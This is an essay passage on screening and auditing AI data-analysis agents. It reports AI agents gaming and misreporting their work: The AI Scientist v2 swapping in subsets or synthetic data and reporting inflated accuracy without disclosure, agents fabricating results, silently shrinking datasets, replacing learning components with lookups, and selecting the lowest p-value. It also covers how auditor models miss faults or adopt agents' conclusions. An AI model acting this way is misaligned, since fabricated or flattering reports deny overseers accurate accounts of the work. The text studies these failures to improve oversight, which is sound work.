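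Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who writes about research quality, reports that the auditors divided the 147 most serious "errors" into 53 major defects and 94 major contested choices. By the auditors' own account, therefore, researchers can disagree about nearly two thirds of them. If only defects counted, at most 53 of the 138 papers, or 38%, could have a serious error. Cowen's post gives only the total.

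One audit finding concerns a paper on a British wealth tax, which assumes that everyone with more than £100 million already pays income tax worth 0.2% of their wealth. According to the audit, the study that the paper cites uses 1.2% for people with between £100 million and £1 billion, and that figure would cut the projected revenue from £10 billion to £8 billion. If the auditors read the study correctly, this looks like a defect (my label, not theirs), because anyone can check the figure against the cited study.

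Another paper assigns the whole corporate tax to shareholders, while government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. The top 1%'s tax rate has fallen by 13 percentage points since 1950 under the paper's assumption, and by 8 to 10 under the agencies' assumptions. Economists have long disagreed about who bears this tax, and calculation alone won't settle the question. A multiverse analysis would include both figures in its results.

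Cowen called for a "radical revaluation" of the research and of the policy arguments that rest on it. Pielke quotes the audit's milder conclusion that no problem was bad enough to overturn a paper's core result outright, and that the direction of the main results generally held up, though the headline magnitudes often did not.

Pielke reports that Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and noted that it appeared six days before Californians voted on a billionaire wealth tax. According to *Proposición 40* (2026), a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, Zucman also replied that many of the supposed errors were methodological choices, that other researchers had debated the papers, and that later work had improved on them. The 94 contested choices support his point about methodological choices, but they have no bearing on the 53 defects, which have to be checked one at a time.

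Of the major and moderate problems in the audit that have a clear direction, 97% overstate the paper's claim (703 to 19 when added up by topic). The authors' choices may have consistently favoured their conclusions. The imbalance could also come from the search, because auditors who examine every assumption behind a claim will mostly find ways to weaken it. Running the same audit on work by economists who reach opposite conclusions would help separate the two explanations. El Espectador reports that Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, used AI to argue that the audit was itself biased.

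The anonymous auditors published their findings but not their code or data, and Pielke criticizes them for this. Outsiders therefore can't check how the auditors separated the 53 from the 94, and the dispute depends heavily on that split.

### Who decides what is reasonable

One objection to all such screening is that "reasonable" has no neutral definition. An auditor that requires survey weights will keep different runs from one that accepts unweighted regressions, and each set will be valid by its own auditor's standards. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards someone chose. They write that automated auditing is necessary at this scale, but leave open how to evaluate the auditors.

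Hullman makes a version of this objection about AI systems that review scientific papers. She separates integrity filtering, which checks whether a work is what it is presented as, from epistemic filtering, which judges its scientific worth from detectable signals such as robustness or preregistration. She thinks current AI is well suited to integrity filtering and can look for plagiarism, fake citations and missing materials. Epistemic filtering relies on signals that metascience, the study of research itself, has not shown to be dependable.

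She surveyed recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation and found 23 that explicitly tie detectable signals to research quality. She includes Bertran and colleagues among those who propose robustness as such a signal, which is a little unfair because the phrase she quotes from their paper describes what other researchers have called for. Her criticism is that a result can survive every check because all the checks share a flaw, and this does apply to their auditor's robustness dimension. For example, if run A's analyst had tried ten models of yellow cards, all ten might well have agreed because they shared the same flaw.

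One reply is that the objection applies to only part of the list. No school of statistics allows an analyst to invent a coefficient when the data file fails to load, and anyone can check the estimand against the instructions. Disagreement about standards mostly affects the third group of dimensions and the robustness checks. Fabricated runs and wrong variables are among the main reasons for having an auditor, so screening is worth doing even if the rest remains contested.

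Where a standard is contested, a team can state the one it used and then try another. Automated auditing makes it practical to screen the same runs twice, once with a rule that requires survey weights and once without. If the pooled result barely changes, the disagreement about weights doesn't matter for that question, but if it changes a lot, readers should see both results. Somebody still has to judge which standards to try, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on that judgement.

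Hullman's remedy is for developers to name each signal, the hidden fact it is supposed to reveal and the decision it informs, then set out how it could fail, how people might misread it and how authors might adapt to it. For the robustness dimension, the hidden fact might be whether an estimate depends on one arbitrary choice. The signal could fail if every check shared the same mistake, and an analyst could adapt by reporting only the checks that agree. Given these weaknesses, the dimension looks useful for flagging a run but too weak to justify rejecting one.

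The exercise can also show which judgments a signal informs. Using a model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman calculated how much a reviewer gains from knowing that a result was statistically significant or that it had replicated. Both facts helped in judging how large the true effect was relative to the noise, but not in judging whether the reported direction was correct.

Hullman doubts that leaving the final decision to people, a common answer to worries about automated review, solves this problem. A busy reviewer is unlikely to work out what a flag implies if the developers can't explain it, and studies of AI-assisted decisions find that people rely too much on the system's output.

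A different approach takes the standard from human practice. *AI "Errors"* (Menkveld, 2026) describes a study that gave AI models the same instructions as 164 human teams, who had each estimated six trends from the same financial dataset. Menkveld and his co-authors call any difference between the AI and human distributions of results an "AI error". This definition treats the humans as the gold standard, which Menkveld grants is debatable.

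Comparing AI analyses with human results doesn't require anyone to write a list of acceptable methods. But the human results include mistakes, so AI analysts that avoided those mistakes would appear wrong. Like any comparison against known results, this one also can't screen a single run, because a sound analysis can differ from those results and a fabricated one can match them.

### What quality ratings explain

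Expert ratings would be a firmer basis for screening if experts could reliably tell better analyses from worse ones, and if the better analyses produced more similar results. Human many-analyst projects have tested this, with mixed findings.

In the soccer project, the estimates had little relationship with either the analysts' ratings of one another's methods or the later expert assessments. But with only 29 teams, a correlation of −.03 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.39 to .34, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Estimates from good analyses might also vary less than those from bad ones while having the same average. That difference would matter most for screening, and a correlation with the size of the estimate could miss it.

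*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), a study of 164 finance teams, reports that results varied less among teams whose work received higher ratings or was easier to reproduce. Variation remained sizeable overall, so the ratings explained only some of it.

A third project suggests the opposite, though it measured the researchers more than their analyses. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and reported the results in *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*. Expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted what a team found. More than 95% of the variance in the numerical results remained unexplained, even after the organisers had coded every analytic decision they could identify.

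These projects compared people who had all loaded the data and made a serious attempt at the question. AI runs also fail in more basic ways, which are easier for an auditor to detect than the flaws the human raters had to judge. Once those failed runs are removed, the results from human analysts give little reason to expect that stricter quality scores would bring the remaining estimates much closer together.

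## What the auditor can read and check

An auditor can detect a failed run only if it has evidence of the failure. Bertran and colleagues' auditor reads the full transcript, but many auditors will have less to read. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems that do research automatically, found that 83% release their code but only 38% release random seeds or a record of what happened during a run.

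### Four kinds of evidence

The table lists five faults that could occur in a run on the soccer data, and whether each kind of evidence would expose them.

| Fault | Report alone | Report and code | Full transcript | Rerunning the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data never loaded and the analyst invented the estimate | Only if the numbers clash | Not if the script looks sound | Yes, no output matches | Yes |
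| The script uses yellow cards and the report says red | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The script drops half the players and the report omits this | Only if the sample size looks wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| The analyst tried 20 specifications and reported one | No | Not if the final script contains only one | Yes | No |
| The data file contains duplicated rows | No | No | Only if the analyst looked for them | No |

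With only the report, an auditor can check whether the estimate, interval and p-value are consistent with each other and whether the described method suits the question, but it can't verify that the description is accurate. With the code, it can also find that the analysis used the wrong column or applied a filter the report doesn't mention. But the analyst may never have run that code, or may have got the reported number from an earlier version.

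The transcript adds the outputs, error messages and abandoned attempts, but it can still omit most of the data. If an analyst loads 146,000 rows and prints five, the auditor has to judge the code without seeing the other rows.

Rerunning an analysis shows only whether the code and data produce the reported number. If the script wrongly uses yellow cards, a rerun returns the same yellow-card estimate, so an auditor needs to read the code as well as run it.

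### Papers with and without their logs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much access to logs and code helps an auditor. The researchers studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning projects and write them up as papers. In machine learning, researchers fit a model to training data, compare versions of it on validation data, and measure its final accuracy on test data not used in the earlier steps.

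The two systems' papers left out important facts. In one experiment, the team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which limited any honest method to about 80% or 70% accuracy. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy of 97% or more. It had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with synthetic data of its own. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this, and a reader who didn't know about the accuracy limit would have seen only an excellent result.

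The team then tested whether an auditor model could detect four faults:

- choosing easy benchmarks, which are the datasets used to compare methods;
- data leakage, where test data gets into the training;
- misuse of metrics, such as reporting only the flattering ones;
- post-hoc selection, where a system tries several methods and reports the one with the best test score.

For each fault, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and labelled them by hand. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To create data leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. The auditor was a May 2025 preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a separate prompt for each fault and answered yes or no, once with the paper alone and once with the paper,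 logs and code.

Luo and colleagues report accuracy and F1, which combines the detection rate and precision. The detection rate is the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags, and precision is the share of flagged projects that are faulty. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), which is low if either rate is low. For data leakage, the auditor with logs and code flagged 83 of the 100 faulty projects and 22 of the 100 sound ones, so its precision was 83/105, or 0.79, and its F1 was 0.81.

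Each cell in the table gives the result from the paper alone, then the result with logs and code. The false rejection rate is the share of sound projects that the auditor flagged.

| Fault | Accuracy | Detection rate | False rejection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% | 0.61 → 0.76 |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% | 0.46 → 0.81 |
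| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% | 0.45 → 0.74 |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% | 0.41 → 0.69 |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% | 0.48 → 0.75 |

The auditor performed about as well as chance when it read only the paper. Access to the logs and code significantly improved its accuracy for all four faults. The improvement was largest for data leakage, which is easy to see in the code.

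The F1 of 0.75 is only 0.08 higher than an auditor would get by flagging every project. Half the projects in the set are faulty, so flagging all of them gives a precision of 0.5, a detection rate of 1, and an F1 of 0.67. The false rejection rate is more informative here. Even with all the evidence, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects.

Post-hoc selection had the lowest scores, possibly because of an error in the prompt. The printed prompt describes post-hoc selection at length but ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently left over from another prompt. If the team ran the prompt as printed, the scores may understate how well the auditor can detect this fault.

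The test was probably also easier than real screening because the auditor knew which fault to look for and had a list of signs to check, whereas a general auditor has to notice the problem unprompted. The team added logs and code at the same time, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, and was light and inexpensive even in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with a newer model, although *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes a similar comparison of one auditor with and without the research trace. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 judged from transcripts and saved files whether AI agents had reproduced published machine-learning results. Its verdicts matched human graders' verdicts with an F1 of 0.82, but this was a different task and had no paper-only condition.

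A stronger model would probably make better use of the logs. It would gain much less from the paper alone, because even a very good reader can find little in a paper that doesn't mention the discarded attempts. I therefore expect the first figure in each cell to change less than the second with stronger models.

### Right number, wrong source

An auditor with the transcript can check whether the reported estimate appears in the output. This check can catch invented results, but it misses a more common problem.

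For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents wrote 135 follow-up papers to recent scientific work. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that never took place or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) then traced numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They found 53 numbers without proper support, 47 of which were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Adjusted for how the team sampled the numbers, that share is 81%. One paper reported an overhead factor of 1.57, but 1.57 appeared in the files only as a time in seconds.

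A search that accepts any number found somewhere in the files passed 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A number's absence from the files also doesn't prove that it is unsupported. Six numbers appeared nowhere in the files, but some came from earlier literature, and others may be results the agent calculated and never saved.

A language model did better than the search but still made many mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 each passage along with the three closest matches from the files, and it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. They also wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. The program accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers but confirmed only about a third of the supported ones. A number it fails to confirm therefore needs a closer look and shouldn't count as false.

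Statistical analysis runs can avoid much of this difficulty if the instructions require the analyst's script to save the main estimate, its interval and its p-value directly from the fitted model under fixed names. An auditor could then find these values without having to work out which of 40 regressions the report describes.

Tracing a number to its source does not catch an error in the source. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) packaged each of 74 correct scientific programs with a log, a results file and a report, then made a faulty copy of every package. In 49 of the copies, the files disagreed with one another. In the other 25, the result was either 1,000 times too large or 5% off, and all the files agreed on the false value. An automatic check that each number matched its cited source caught all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 consistent ones.

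An auditor model caught 23 of those 25 in four readings, usually by working out the answer from the code. Two of the 23 findings relied on wrong calculations. The model could work out answers this way because the programs were small. No model can fit a regression to the soccer file just by reading it, so for most data analyses somebody has to run the code.

An AI analyst can't easily forge a transcript, because the software around it records the outputs. But it can write a script that prints a constant, and the transcript will contain a genuine output line with a made-up number. An auditor can catch this by reading the code, which is one reason to require the script as well as the transcript.

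Faults in the data are harder still to find by reading. Dong gave the auditor 280 tables of 120 rows, each with a description of its columns, and planted a fault in half of them. The auditor flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, which code can count instantly, and none of the 20 with a shuffled target variable. But it caught some errors that the checking program missed, including a mean atomic radius that was impossible given the range of the radii, because one value was in the wrong unit. The program caught 92 of the 140 faulty tables, the auditor 65, and the two together 112.

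### Auditors that adopt the report's conclusion

More text can also make an auditor worse, because a report gives the analyst's conclusion along with the evidence, and the auditor may accept that conclusion without checking it. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested this in a simulated six-step supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. An AI agent handled each step and filed a report. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures, and asked an auditor model which step it had entered at.

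Agents that noticed a problem could name the step they suspected. Often, every agent that did so named the wrong step, or no agent named one. The table shows the auditor's accuracy for chains of GPT-4.1 Mini agents. The middle column shows its accuracy on the same reports after Arslan deleted the clause naming the suspected step.

| | Filed reports | Reports without the suspected step | Original documents |
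|---|---|---|---|
| No agent named the true step | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| At least one agent named it | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |

Random guessing among the five steps would be right 20% of the time. The auditor was right only 4.1% of the time, because it nearly always picked a step that some agent had suggested. The deletion removed no observations, so the stated conclusion must have caused much of the loss of accuracy. It can't have caused all of it, since the auditor still did better with the original documents.

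Deleting the clause also lowered accuracy by about 15 points when at least one agent had named the true step. Whether hiding conclusions helps overall therefore depends on how often they are wrong. If *w* is the share of cases in which no agent named the true step, the average gain in points is 41.2*w* − 14.7(1 − *w*), which is positive when *w* exceeds about 26%. For chains of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, deletion raised accuracy by 26.7 points when no agent had named the true step and lowered it by 9.0 points otherwise, so the threshold is about 25%.

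Those results used a mid-tier auditor, but stronger auditors still had the problem. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, deleting the clause raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39 points when no agent had named the true step. In the other cases, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 30 points, though the 1.5-point drop was indistinguishable from zero. In a second simulation, of a software delivery process, the gains were 48 and 61 points, with no clear loss of accuracy in the other cases.

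Arslan also argues that such auditors pass on agents' accusations but rarely make their own. The auditor blamed nobody in 7,996 cases that had no defect and no complaint from any agent. This is weak evidence that auditors rarely make their own accusations, because blaming nobody was the right answer in those cases. The evidence that they pass on accusations is stronger. When an agent raised a false alarm about a sound chain, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases for one set of agents and 63% for the other.

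I wouldn't carry over the 4.1% or the 26% threshold from Arslan's supply chain to data analysis. Arslan's auditor had to pick one of several steps, while an auditor of analysis runs has to decide whether a method is valid. The supply chain records were also synthetic, and the restricted auditor had little besides the filed reports to check a suspicion against, whereas an auditor with the full transcript can look up the regression.

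The mechanism, however, could easily operate in an audit of an analysis run. Reports often include sentences such as "the model's assumptions were satisfied" or "results were robust to alternative specifications", and these are conclusions about validity, the very thing the auditor has to judge. A sensible precaution is to have the auditor examine the code and outputs and write down its findings before it reads the report. It still needs the report afterwards, to check that the description matches the work. (Hiding the numerical estimate is a separate measure, aimed at a preference for certain results.)

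### Running the code again

The auditor can rerun the analysis and compare the result with the reported number instead of relying on its opinion of that number. The rerun should start from the original data file in a fresh environment, with the same software versions and random seed. A rerun that started from a file the analyst had already cleaned would miss any mistake in the cleaning.

Outsiders often can't rerun an automated analysis because files are missing. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 repositories generated by automated research agents and found that 79 lacked a dataset or trained model needed for the check and 10 lacked the source code. A team that runs its own AI analysts can keep all of these files, and a typical regression takes seconds, so the team has little reason to skip the rerun. Retraining a large machine-learning model, however, may cost too much. The auditor in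 *RECLAIM* works without repeating the experiment. It treats the agent's report as unverified, traces each number to the execution that produced it, and recomputes scores from saved outputs when the record leaves doubt.

The comparison also needs a tolerance, since harmless differences in software can change the last digits. Dong's reruns missed four faults because they used a standard setting that ignores very small absolute differences. Such a setting would pass a reported value of 0.000000002 when the true value is 0.000000000002, although the reported value is 1,000 times too large. For a regression, measuring the gap against the standard error makes more sense. A gap of a hundredth of a standard error doesn't matter, but a gap of half a standard error needs an explanation.

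Code can run without errors and still not do what the report describes. *Beyond Execution* (2026) found research agents that silently reduced datasets or training time, or replaced a component meant to learn the answer with one that looked it up. Rerunning the code could miss any of these changes.

### Shuffling the data

Another kind of test changes the data so that the right answer is known. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled every column of a dataset independently. Doing this to the soccer data would destroy any link between skin tone and red cards, so an analyst that still reported one would be responding to something other than the data.

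The team had GPT-5.2-Codex analyze 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, and answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They collected 100 answers per dataset on real data and 100 on shuffled data. They also varied the input in five ways that shouldn't affect a competent analyst: adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic ones, swapping the column names, adding a statement that the answer was probably yes, and adding a statement that it was probably no. Swapping names seems less harmless than the other changes, since the analyst has to notice that the names are misleading, but the type of change explained less than 6% of the variance in the answers for every dataset.

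A positive conclusion had to pass two checks. The Yes check required the average answer on real data to be significantly above 50. The Overlap check required the answers on real and shuffled data to be clearly different. It measured the area that the two distributions share, ∫ min(*f*, *g*) d*x*, where *f* and *g* are their densities. This area is 0 when the distributions are completely separate and 1 when they are identical, and the team set an upper limit of 0.2.

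Before using the checks on real data, the team tested them on artificial outcomes with a known amount of signal. With no signal, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, the answers generally became more positive and overlapped less with those from shuffled data.

On the real outcomes, five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. The table shows six of these datasets.

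| Question | Average answer, shuffled | Average answer, real | Overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned soccer players get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check |
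| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

An analyst that only repeated the published finding, as some of Bertran and colleagues' analysts did, would also reach that finding on shuffled soccer data. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 23 on the shuffled data, so its answers depended mostly on the data.

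A failed check doesn't necessarily mean the analysis is bad. In the five datasets that failed both checks, the analyst usually answered no, which may well be right. On the schools dataset, the analyst's average answer was 56 on real data and 17 on shuffled data, so the data clearly affected its answers. The dataset still failed the Overlap check, largely because the answers on the real data were so spread out. The team takes this failure as a sign that the positive conclusion may not be grounded in the data, but "unstable" seems a better description than "ungrounded".

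The individual failures on shuffled data are more worrying. In one run on the affairs data, the analyst obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of a link, yet it answered 80 out of 100 in favour of a link. In other runs, it tried several models and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value. An auditor reading the transcript should catch the first mistake easily.

Rewolinski and colleagues also tested whether reading an analysis could replace rerunning it. A second agent read each analysis and its code, without running anything, and estimated how many of 100 slightly different but reasonable reanalyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only weakly with what the other runs had found (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data). This suggests that reading one run reveals little about how the others would turn out. It doesn't show that auditors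 are bad at judging validity, because the agent wasn't doing that.

The main drawback of these checks is that they can't show whether a particular run should count. They assess how an analyst behaves on a dataset, which takes many runs. Five to ten were enough for most datasets, but the mortgage question needed close to 100.

An auditor could adapt the same idea to single runs, though Rewolinski and colleagues didn't try this. Instead of repeating the whole analysis, the auditor could rerun only the finished script on, say, 500 shuffled copies of the data. A sound script should give a p-value below 0.05 on about 5% of them. A soccer script that ignores the repeated rows for each player might have standard errors that are too small by a factor of 1.3. If the auditor shuffles skin tones among players and keeps each player's rows together, that script will give a p-value below 0.05 on about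 13% of the copies, far enough above 5% to reveal the fault.

The test misses the fault if the auditor shuffles skin tones row by row, because this also breaks up the repetition that caused the problem, and the faulty script passes at about 5%. The test would also miss a specification search that left only the winning model in the script. To detect that, the auditor has to repeat the search on shuffled data or read the transcript.

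## Screening before or after the estimate is known

Bertran and colleagues' auditor has a run's estimate when it judges the method. An auditor could instead judge the method before it receives the estimate. The argument for this order is that a reviewer who knows the result may judge the method by it, accepting a regression that shows the expected effect but searching for faults in the same regression when it shows no effect. Every rejection might then cite a genuine fault, yet the accepted analyses would still be biased towards the expected answer.

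### Do results affect judgments of method?

Experiments suggest that knowing a study's results affects how human reviewers judge its methods. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were much harsher when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. In 2010 Emerson and colleagues sent about 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals a made-up trial that either found a difference between treatments or found none. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers gave the methods an average of 8.24 out of 10 in the version that found a difference and 7.53 in the version that found none. Reviewers of the version that found a difference also caught fewer of the errors planted in both, an average of 0.41 against 0.85.

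Missed errors matter more than scores for screening, because an auditor's main job is to find faults. Reviewers caught less than one error on average, even in the version they examined more closely. Hiding the result might have made them fairer without making them good at finding errors.

Records from real journals are harder to interpret. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, a study of drug trials submitted to eight medical journals, evaluated the editorial process as a whole and did not examine the reviewers' part separately.

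The evidence for AI models is less direct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of models that act as judges. A judge with this bias overlooks mistakes in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. The correct result of an open research question is unknown, but an auditor may have information about the expected result, as it probably does for the soccer data.

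Model reviewers also respond to information unrelated to method. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) compared the ratings that models gave to papers under higher-ranked and lower-ranked author affiliations. Across nine sets of results, the higher-ranked affiliation got the better rating 64.5% to 94.2% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased reviewer. These rates measure how often models preferred the higher-ranked affiliation, not how strongly. A p-value can probably sway a model too, though this is an inference from the effect of affiliation.

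A simple, direct test would be to change the sign or size of the estimate wherever it appears in a finished soccer run and see whether the auditor's verdict on the method changes. Bertran and colleagues report no such test.

The argument also depends on reviewers being able to judge a method without seeing its result. Journals have tried this with human reviewers. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* announced a pilot at the journal *BMC Psychology* in which authors submit a finished manuscript with the results removed. Editors and reviewers decide whether to accept it provisionally based on the rationale and methods alone, and may then check in a second stage that the results follow from those methods. An earlier pilot at a politics journal found such reviews feasible and acceptable to authors and reviewers, although few people took part.

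### Faults that appear only afterwards

A reviewer who sees only a plan can't tell whether the analyst followed it. Some analysts in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs invented their results, and they may well have had sound plans. The reviewer also can't catch errors made after the plan is written, such as typing the wrong column name in place of the red-card column, or drawing conclusions that the results don't support.

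Many analyses have no plan to review. An AI analyst usually looks at the data, tries a model, reads the output and changes the model. By the time its method is final, it has seen a series of estimates, and hiding them from the auditor doesn't undo their influence on the analyst. A team that wanted to judge the method before any result exists would have to make the analyst commit to a specification first, which would rule out some sensible adjustments as well as bad ones.

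These objections show that screening the method first is not enough, but they don't establish that the same auditor should judge the method and check the result at the same time.

### An auditor that reads the conclusion

As Bertran and colleagues state, their filtering rule itself ignores the direction and size of a run's conclusion. But the rule relies on a verdict from an auditor that has read the estimate, and two of the auditor's scoring dimensions depend on that estimate.

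Conclusion discipline has to depend on the result. A run that answers "supported" has more ways to lose points, because that answer is wrong whenever the evidence is weak, absent or in the opposite direction, whereas "not supported" is wrong only when the evidence for the hypothesis is clear.

The robustness dimension penalises borderline results because it gives its top score only when checks agree. Suppose an analyst runs five independent checks and counts each as support if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. All five agree about 88% of the time if the true effect is zero and about 90% of the time if it is four standard errors, but only 6% of the time if it is two standard errors, although the analyst's method is the same in all three cases. Real checks agree more often because they use the same data, but borderline results would still score worst.

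It is unclear how much this affected the verdicts. The auditor excluded 21% of runs from the persona that doubted the hypothesis and 22% from the persona that believed it. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because the two personas reached fairly similar conclusions. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis is better evidence, and it was almost the same before and after screening for these personas and the standard one. A strong preference for either conclusion would have changed that share, but a moderate one might not have, since the auditor excluded only about a fifth of the runs.

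For the confirmation-seeking personas, screening lowered the share of supportive runs much more, especially on the METR data. Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the auditor removing aggressive analytic strategies. This is plausible, and a good auditor should remove them. But the same analysts produced both the aggressive methods and the favourable results, so we can't tell from these figures whether the auditor was responding to the methods or the results.

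### Rating the choices first

Gao and Xiao built a system that rates analytic choices before it computes their results. They call it agentic multiverse analysis and applied it to ten published studies from a management journal, which they label A to J to protect the authors. Separate AI agents do the work in a fixed order:

1. One agent drafts a file with the paper's main claim and published estimates, which a person reviews. Another agent recomputes those estimates from the authors' data, and nothing else starts until they match.
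2. A third agent lists the choices a competent researcher would face and every plausible option for each, including options it suspects are wrong. Its instructions forbid it to assess validity.
3. An independent agent rates each option valid, questionable or invalid and gives a reason, using the three conditions of Simonsohn and colleagues. It also selects the combinations to run and fixes the method for calculating p-values.
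4. Another agent writes and runs a script for the selected combinations. If one can't be run, the agent has to record that and may not substitute something similar.
5. A reviewing agent checks the script against the ratings and recomputes three randomly chosen results. A serious fault sends the script back.

Two more agents compare the findings with the paper's text and assemble a report from the script's output. The median cost per paper was $56, and the median agent time was 3.2 hours.

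Across the ten papers, the agents listed 1,857 options. The rating agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. For each paper, the system then combined the valid options for the four to eight most important choices, added a limited number of questionable ones and held all other choices fixed. This produced 1,755 estimates in total.

Paper H shows why it helps to fix the p-value method in advance. Its treatment was randomly assigned, so the rating agent chose randomisation inference, which redraws the assignment many times and counts how often chance alone produces an estimate as large as the real one. None of the 180 specifications was statistically significant by this method. A bootstrap, which approximates the uncertainty by simulating new datasets from the existing one, gave a significant result for the paper's own specification. Anyone who saw both results before choosing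 a method could have picked the one that supported the conclusion they wanted.

The ratings were not fully blind, though, because the system had already reproduced the published estimate. Gao and Xiao's statement that the agent fixes the method before any estimate exists is therefore true only of the alternatives. The rating agent also has information about which options the paper used, and could easily infer that they had given a publishable result.

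The system also changed methods after it had computed the estimates. Paper A compares outcomes before and after the date of a policy change. To test whether its results could be due to chance, the system recomputed them at 172 false dates. The code reviewer found that the time windows around most of the nearby false dates included the real one, so the policy's effect could contaminate the comparison. The system moved the false dates further away, and the p-values for its two summary measures fell from 0.09 and 0.12 to 0.035 and 0.006. The correction was reasonable, but it made non-significant results significant, and the reviewer had access to the results when it requested the change.

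The code reviews found five faults serious enough to block the results and 41 other major ones. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers. The agents were working from a written list of approved specifications and still averaged more than four of these faults per paper, so the code needs checking even when the method has been approved in advance.

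Some faults in the method itself also appear only when somebody runs it. In Paper J, the published procedure gave nearly all the weight in the comparison group to a single observation. Of the 91 specifications that supported the paper's conclusion, 90 also showed an "effect" before the treatment had begun. An auditor could find these faults by inspecting the weights and running the pre-treatment test while the main estimate stays hidden.

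### Three headline choices rated invalid

In three papers, the rating agent called the authors' own headline choice invalid.

| Paper | The authors' choice | The agent's objection | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adjusting for certain control variables | Some were measured after the policy began, so the policy may have affected them | Without the controls, the median estimate was about half the published one |
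| C | Clustering standard errors by a smaller unit than the area that received the treatment | This overstates how much independent information the data contain | The p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.150 |
| D | Analysing a particular subsample | Membership depended on a choice made after treatment | The agent excluded the subsample from the main analysis |

The objection to Paper C is standard in econometrics and does not change the estimate itself. About 95% of the specifications still gave estimates in the published direction, but only 3% were statistically significant. For Paper A, the agent also noted that two control variables jumped at the policy date, with p-values of 0.046 and 0.048. Those jumps would be weak evidence on their own, especially with several controls to test, so the timing of the measurements is the stronger objection.

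No independent experts graded these ratings. People reviewed the initial file and the final reports but changed no verdicts. Gao and Xiao keep the papers' identities and the detailed assessments confidential, which protects the original authors but prevents outsiders from checking whether an "invalid" rating was fair.

The main support for the ratings is agreement between models. Claude Opus 5 produced the original ratings. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models gave the same rating to 221 of 334 matched options (66%). This is far from consensus but well above the 40% or so expected if each model had assigned the three ratings at random in the overall proportions. That chance estimate is approximate because the matched options came from the most important choices, where the proportions may differ. Only 17 of the 113 disagreements were between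 "valid" and "invalid". The rest involved "questionable", which suggests that the models mostly differed over how serious a problem was.

Agreement was 74% on technical choices, such as the estimator, and 60% on choices about what to measure and in whom. The second kind requires more knowledge of the subject and includes two of the choices rated invalid, the controls in Paper A and the subsample in Paper D.

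The two models reached the same overall conclusion about six papers. For three others, including Paper H, they disagreed about the p-value method. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the bootstrap for Paper H, under which 38% of specifications supported the published conclusion, compared with none under the original choice. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, rated the options for four papers. It agreed with the other two on Paper B, where textbooks give the answer. It also preferred the bootstrap for Paper H, but did not endorse any method for the headline p-value in Papers A and D.

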